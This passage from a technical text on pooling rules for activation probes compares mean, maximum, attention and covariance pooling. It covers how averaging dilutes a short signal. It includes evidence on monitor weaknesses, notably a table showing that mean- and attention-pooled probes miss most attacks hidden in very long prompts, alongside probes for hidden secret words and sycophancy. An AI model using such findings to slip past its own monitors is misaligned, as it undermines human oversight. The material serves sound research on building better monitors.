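### The same text from different checkpoints

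Making the texts identical does not remove every confound if the classes come from different networks. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They made four copies, or checkpoints, for each of five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon". They then used a probe on the mean activation over the response to predict which secret word the model had been trained on, or whether it was the original model.

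| Response | Accuracy at layers 9, 18 and 27 (%) |
|---|---|
| Hint about the word | 99.6–99.9 |
| Fixed neutral text, the same for every checkpoint | 100.0 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 98.3–99.7 |

For the fixed texts, the user's message and the response were the same across checkpoints, so a text-only baseline could do no better than chance. Neither could a layer-0 probe, because the fine-tuning left the embeddings unchanged. But the probe that reached near-perfect accuracy may have identified the checkpoint rather than the secret word. Examples from every checkpoint appeared in both the training and test folds, and fine-tuning on any data leaves a trace, as Zolfaghari found with correct and incorrect answers. Bersia and Gaintseva point this out and do not treat the accuracy as proof that the probe detects the concept.

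These data allow a better test than the three reasoning benchmarks do, because each word has four checkpoints, and one can train a probe on some of them and test it on the others. The researchers did something close to this when they trained probes on one type of fine-tuning and tested them on another, so that every word was tested on a new checkpoint. They report that the probes transferred well. This is stronger evidence for a trace of the word itself than the 98 to 100 percent within mixed folds, although checkpoints with the same secret word were also trained on overlapping conversations. Fine-tuning another checkpoint for each word on entirely new conversations would show whether the probe depends on that overlap.

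## What other pooling rules reveal, and what averaging gains

Two further checks take less effort than writing matched texts or fine-tuning extra checkpoints, because they need only the activations a researcher has already stored. The researcher can split a pooled score into contributions from single tokens, or replace the average with another pooling rule. Both checks help locate the signal within a text, but neither shows what the signal is.

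### Token contributions to a pooled score

A mean-pooled probe's score is the average of its token scores, so the amount by which a text's score exceeds a reference score divides exactly among its n tokens:

contribution of token i = w·(hᵢ − m) / n

Here m is a reference vector, such as the average activation over all training texts. Without a reference, the contributions can mislead. For example, if w·h is about 50 for every token and b is −50, each token seems to raise the score a lot, although none of them distinguishes the classes.

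Suppose complaints of 100 tokens score 0.3 higher on average than thank-you notes. Two cue words that each score 15 higher would produce this gap, and so would a shift of 0.3 in every token. To tell which, one can drop the two highest-scoring tokens from the average of every text in both classes and recompute the AUROC. Dropping them removes most of the gap if cue words produced it, but barely changes the gap if every token is shifted.

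Even when a word's activations are dropped, later tokens may still carry information about it, because the model processed the word. Deleting the word from the text and running the model again removes that information too. McKenzie and colleagues did this with a message asking whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". Their attention probe rated the original message as high-stakes, but rated it as low-stakes after they deleted "emergency".

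Grouping the scores by token shows whether the classes use different words or the same words score differently:

gap = sum over v of [f₁(v) − f₀(v)] · s̄(v) + sum over v of f̄(v) · [s₁(v) − s₀(v)]

Here f₁(v) and f₀(v) are the frequencies of token v in complaints and thank-you notes, s₁(v) and s₀(v) are its average scores in each, and a bar marks the average of the two classes. If "refund" scores 10 everywhere and makes up 4 percent of complaints but 1 percent of thank-you notes, it adds 0.3 to the first sum. If "the" makes up 5 percent of both but scores 6 higher in complaints, it adds 0.3 to the second. At layer 0 the second sum is zero, apart from effects of position. A large second sum at a later layer means that context affects the scores, though that context may just be a nearby "refund".

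Template tokens should be treated as a separate group. Bajwa and Poesio excluded them, though they made up 53 percent of the tokens in the high-stakes training texts, because they are identical in both classes and dilute the signal. However, if the template had constant activations and made up exactly 53 percent of every text, including it would shrink the noise as much as the signal, and the AUROC for a given direction would stay the same. Including the template does harm when its share of the tokens varies with text length or when its own activations are noisy.

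### Other ways to pool

In the table, sᵢ is the score of token i, and a₁ to aₙ are positive weights that add up to one.

| Rule | Score of the text | Signal it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n | a small shift in most tokens |
| Maximum | the largest sᵢ | one strong token |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average over M neighbouring tokens | one short passage |
| Softmax | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/φ) | a few high-scoring tokens |
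| Attention | the same sum, with aᵢ proportional to exp(q·hᵢ) | tokens of a kind the probe has learned to look for |
| Covariance | a weighted sum of averages of (l·hᵢ)(r·hᵢ) | features that occur together or vary more |

The constant φ places the softmax rule between the mean (large φ) and the maximum (φ close to zero).

Covariance pooling multiplies two learned projections of each token, l·hᵢ and r·hᵢ, and averages the products. It can separate texts whose average activations are identical. For example, token values of 1 and −1 have the same mean as 0 and 0, but their squares average 1 instead of 0. Sarfati and colleagues used such probes to predict whether a model's forecasts would come true. The probes ranked forecasts about as well as attention probes did, and their probabilities were closer to the actual success rates. But multiplying two features can also compute their exclusive or.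 If a token's activation contains the sentiment of an adjective and the presence of "not" as separate features, a covariance probe can combine them itself, so its success wouldn't show that the network had combined them.

Multiple-instance learning assumes that a text is positive if at least one of its tokens is, and the probe is trained without being told which tokens those are. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, apply this to true, false and unverifiable statements. They first train a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the gap between classes, to find the most informative tokens in positive statements. They then relabel the highest-scoring tokens as positive and all others as negative, and train a second classifier on these token labels. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" can become positive, because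 the earlier words do not yet make a claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that last-token probes rely on the model to carry the evidence to the end of the sentence. Their assumption that one positive token is enough fits properties that a single token can settle, but it fits equally well when a confounding cue word separates the classes.

The earlier worked examples show how much the choice of pooling rule can matter. Both use a text of 100 tokens with independent noise. In one, every token is shifted by 0.3σ, and in the other, a single token is shifted by 3σ and the rest are not shifted.

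| Rule | AUROC, small shift in every token | AUROC, large shift in one token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Max pooling scores below the 0.98 of a probe that reads only the decisive token, because the highest of 99 noise values is typically about 2.5σ and often higher.

### High-stakes conversations, familiar and new

McKenzie and colleagues compared most of these rules on high-stakes conversations, where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six datasets from other sources. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best and differed only slightly. The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916. The mean probe was strongest when there were few training texts.

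The last-token probe consistently performed poorly, so the model had apparently not gathered the relevant information at that position in a form the probe could use. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires every token. Probes using maximum rules came close to the best probes only on a set of doctor–patient dialogues, where a few specific words may determine the label.

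A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same texts did much worse than the attention probe on the new datasets. This is good evidence that the probe transfers better than word counts do, but two things weakened the baseline. The researchers had already used a word-count classifier to remove training texts dominated by words such as "minor" and "trivial", so word counts were less useful on the texts that remained. They also wrote the training texts in four languages, which leaves fewer examples of each word. A layer-0 probe, or a TF-IDF classifier trained on part of each new dataset, would better show how well words alone predict the label.

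Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on 3,000 of these texts, using the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their mean-pooled logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out texts from the same source but only 0.774 on real conversations between people and an AI assistant. The attention probe fell from 0.996 to 0.755, and the two last-token probes scored about 0.69 on the conversations.

McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached about 0.96 on the same conversations. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the difference, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because McKenzie and colleagues' probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.887 over the six datasets. The smaller training set may also have contributed.

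For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, last-token probes did best and mean-pooled probes did worst, on both familiar and new data. The replies share a fixed opening and usually differ only in the last word, so averaging dilutes the difference. In one example, 38 percent of the attention probe's weight fell on that word. But Bajwa and Poesio did not test whether their probes distinguish sycophancy from justified agreement, which also repeats the user's answer. The best last-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 on new data, but this may partly measure repetition.

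### Attacks hidden in very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested several probes, including the mean-pooled probe for Gemini that missed nearly all attacks in long prompts. Those prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and all the probes in the table were trained only on shorter ones.

| Probe | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
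| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Maximum, 20 learned scores per token | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens, then maximum | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |

The two linear probes are trained the same way, on averaged activations, and differ only in how they score a new prompt. The second takes the highest value of a moving average over token scores. The activations therefore contained a usable signal at the attack, which averaging over the whole prompt hid.

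Attention weights don't solve the problem, because they also have to add up to one. A 50-token attack in a 200-token prompt gets half the weight only if its relevance values exceed those of the other tokens by ln(150/50), or about 1.1. In a 900,000-token prompt the required margin is 9.8, and training on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn a margin that large.

A maximum has the opposite weakness, because each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If a threshold gives false alarms on 1 percent of harmless 1,000-token texts, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens would set off an alarm more than 99.9 percent of the time, assuming its 900 stretches of 1,000 tokens are independent. Averaging scores within short windows and taking the highest average helps, because an isolated high score then has less effect. An attention probe trained on long prompts also did well, missing 1.34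 percent of long attacks and flagging 1.17 percent of harmless long prompts, but training it took 22 times the resources.

### Harmless texts full of technical terms

Rules that favour a few high-scoring tokens are prone to false positives when harmless texts contain alarming words. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false positives in probes for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Their probe averages the token scores in every window of 16 neighbouring tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores. During training, a penalty discourages isolated high scores in harmless texts.

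The aim is to require evidence from several places, but the averaging rule alone doesn't guarantee this. The windows overlap, so a single token belongs to up to 16 of them, and one very high score can put eight windows at the top. Any protection against a single alarming word must come mainly from the penalty and from the other tokens in each window, which dilute the word's score.

To test the probe, the researchers combined 64 biological terms with 12 harmless contexts, such as crossword clues and typo corrections. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a prompt for each combination, and the researchers kept the 448 that a second model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe, as well as a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary test sets. The new probe's AUROC was higher than an earlier window-based probe's by 1.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.7 points on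 Qwen3 8B. Most probes also flagged strategy questions about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

No pooling rule was best in every case. The table shows results on Llama 3.1 8B for two tasks, measured by AUROC restricted to false alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent.

| Task | Mean | Softmax | Attention | Eight highest windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons requests against harmless chemistry questions | 30.6 | 65.8 | 52.3 | 68.0 |
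| High- against low-stakes medical notes | 88.5 | 84.1 | 90.3 | 79.9 |

Weapons-related exchanges average about 3,000 tokens and high-stakes ones about 300, as He and colleagues point out. Averaging does poorly on the chemical task, which is consistent with dilution, but on medical notes it beats both rules that favour high-scoring passages.

### What averaging keeps

Averaging discards how a text's token activations vary around their mean. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measure how much this matters when comparing two texts. They scale each text's activations so that its average has length 1, then calculate

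loss = (1 − D) · V

D is a quarter of the squared distance between the two averages. V uses covariance matrices to measure how differently the token activations spread around those averages. Both range from 0 to 1. The loss is high when the averages nearly coincide but the spreads differ, because only the information that averaging discards could then distinguish the texts.

The researchers applied this to 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. The loss averaged 0.396 for BERT, an older language model, but only 0.029 and 0.018 for E5 and GTE, two encoders fine-tuned from BERT to produce useful text vectors. Fine-tuning reduced the loss for most models, though it raised the loss for one encoder based on MiniLM from 0.242 to 0.313. Encoders with a lower loss tended to do better on practical tasks.

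Hara and colleagues trace the low losses to token activations that lie close together within each text. Averaging such similar activations discards little, but it also has less noise to cancel. The low losses for fine-tuned encoders may not apply to the language models that researchers usually probe, because those models weren't trained to produce good averages. The measure also covers all dimensions at once, so a small loss doesn't guarantee that the information about a particular label survives averaging.

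*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) gives more direct evidence for averaging in text-generating models. It uses kernel alignment, which checks whether items that are similar in one set of vectors are also similar in another. Averages over the tokens a model generates match reference representations better than any single token, maximum pooling or attention pooling does, for descriptions of images, reasoning and protein data. Kernel alignment does not fit a boundary to labels, so the result can't come from having few texts in many dimensions, as a probe's training score can.

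Averaging prompt tokens doesn't bring this benefit, perhaps because most prompt tokens, unlike generated ones, cannot draw on the whole prompt. Combining vectors from different parts of an answer, or from separately generated answers, also improves the match. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* argues that meaning is spread across the generated tokens. However, cancelling noise would produce some of the same improvement. The average also reflects which words the model wrote, and these may be enough to show which items are similar.

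Averaging can also work well enough in practice. Sarfati and colleagues found that a mean-pooled probe on GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the models they tested, predicted which forecasts were correct with an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.790 for the best covariance probe and 0.669 for the model's own stated confidence. But how well averaging works depends on how long the evidence lasts. In audio models, pooling over a whole recording can hide brief events, much as it hides an attack in a long prompt.

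### When rounding ruins an average

Averaging can also perform poorly because of a numerical error. A 2026 paper on probe trajectories, which follow a probe's score from token to token, corrected its average-pooling baseline because low-precision arithmetic had reduced the baseline's performance to near chance.

Class averages often differ only slightly, so rounding them can erase the difference. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/16 between 8 and 16, so averages of 10.00 and 10.02 both round to 10. Rounding each token before averaging loses less information, because noise makes some values round up and others down, and the errors largely cancel. Summing the tokens in bfloat16 is riskier. A running sum of ones stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Converting activations to 32-bit numbers before summing them, and keeping the average in that format,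 avoids both problems.

### Why agreement between rules is weak evidence

Several pooling rules can give nearly the same high score because they all pick up the same superficial feature. Suppose every complaint contains the word "refund" and no thank-you note does. Probes using any of five pooling rules could then reach an AUROC of 1.0 without detecting anything else about complaints. Mean pooling reflects how often the word appears, and max pooling reflects its strongest occurrence. An attention probe can learn to give the word most of the weight, and a covariance probe can use the square of the word's signal. A last-token probe can also succeed if the model's attention has carried information about "refund" to the final token.

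Agreement between pooling rules is evidence against explanations that apply to only one rule. If a maximum over content tokens works as well as the mean, the first token's share of the average is probably not what separates the classes. But differences in vocabulary, source or writing style can affect every rule. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes experiment, all five probes scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data, then between 0.20 and 0.28 lower on real conversations.

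Disagreement between pooling rules is more informative, provided that only the rule changes. Retraining the probe for each rule also changes its direction, as in the experiment with two deception probes. Keeping w fixed avoids this. If the maximum then does much better than the mean, a few tokens probably carry the signal, and reading them in context may show whether they are cue words. If the mean does much better, the signal is probably spread over many tokens, and could be a concept that affects the whole text or dozens of small differences in word frequency.
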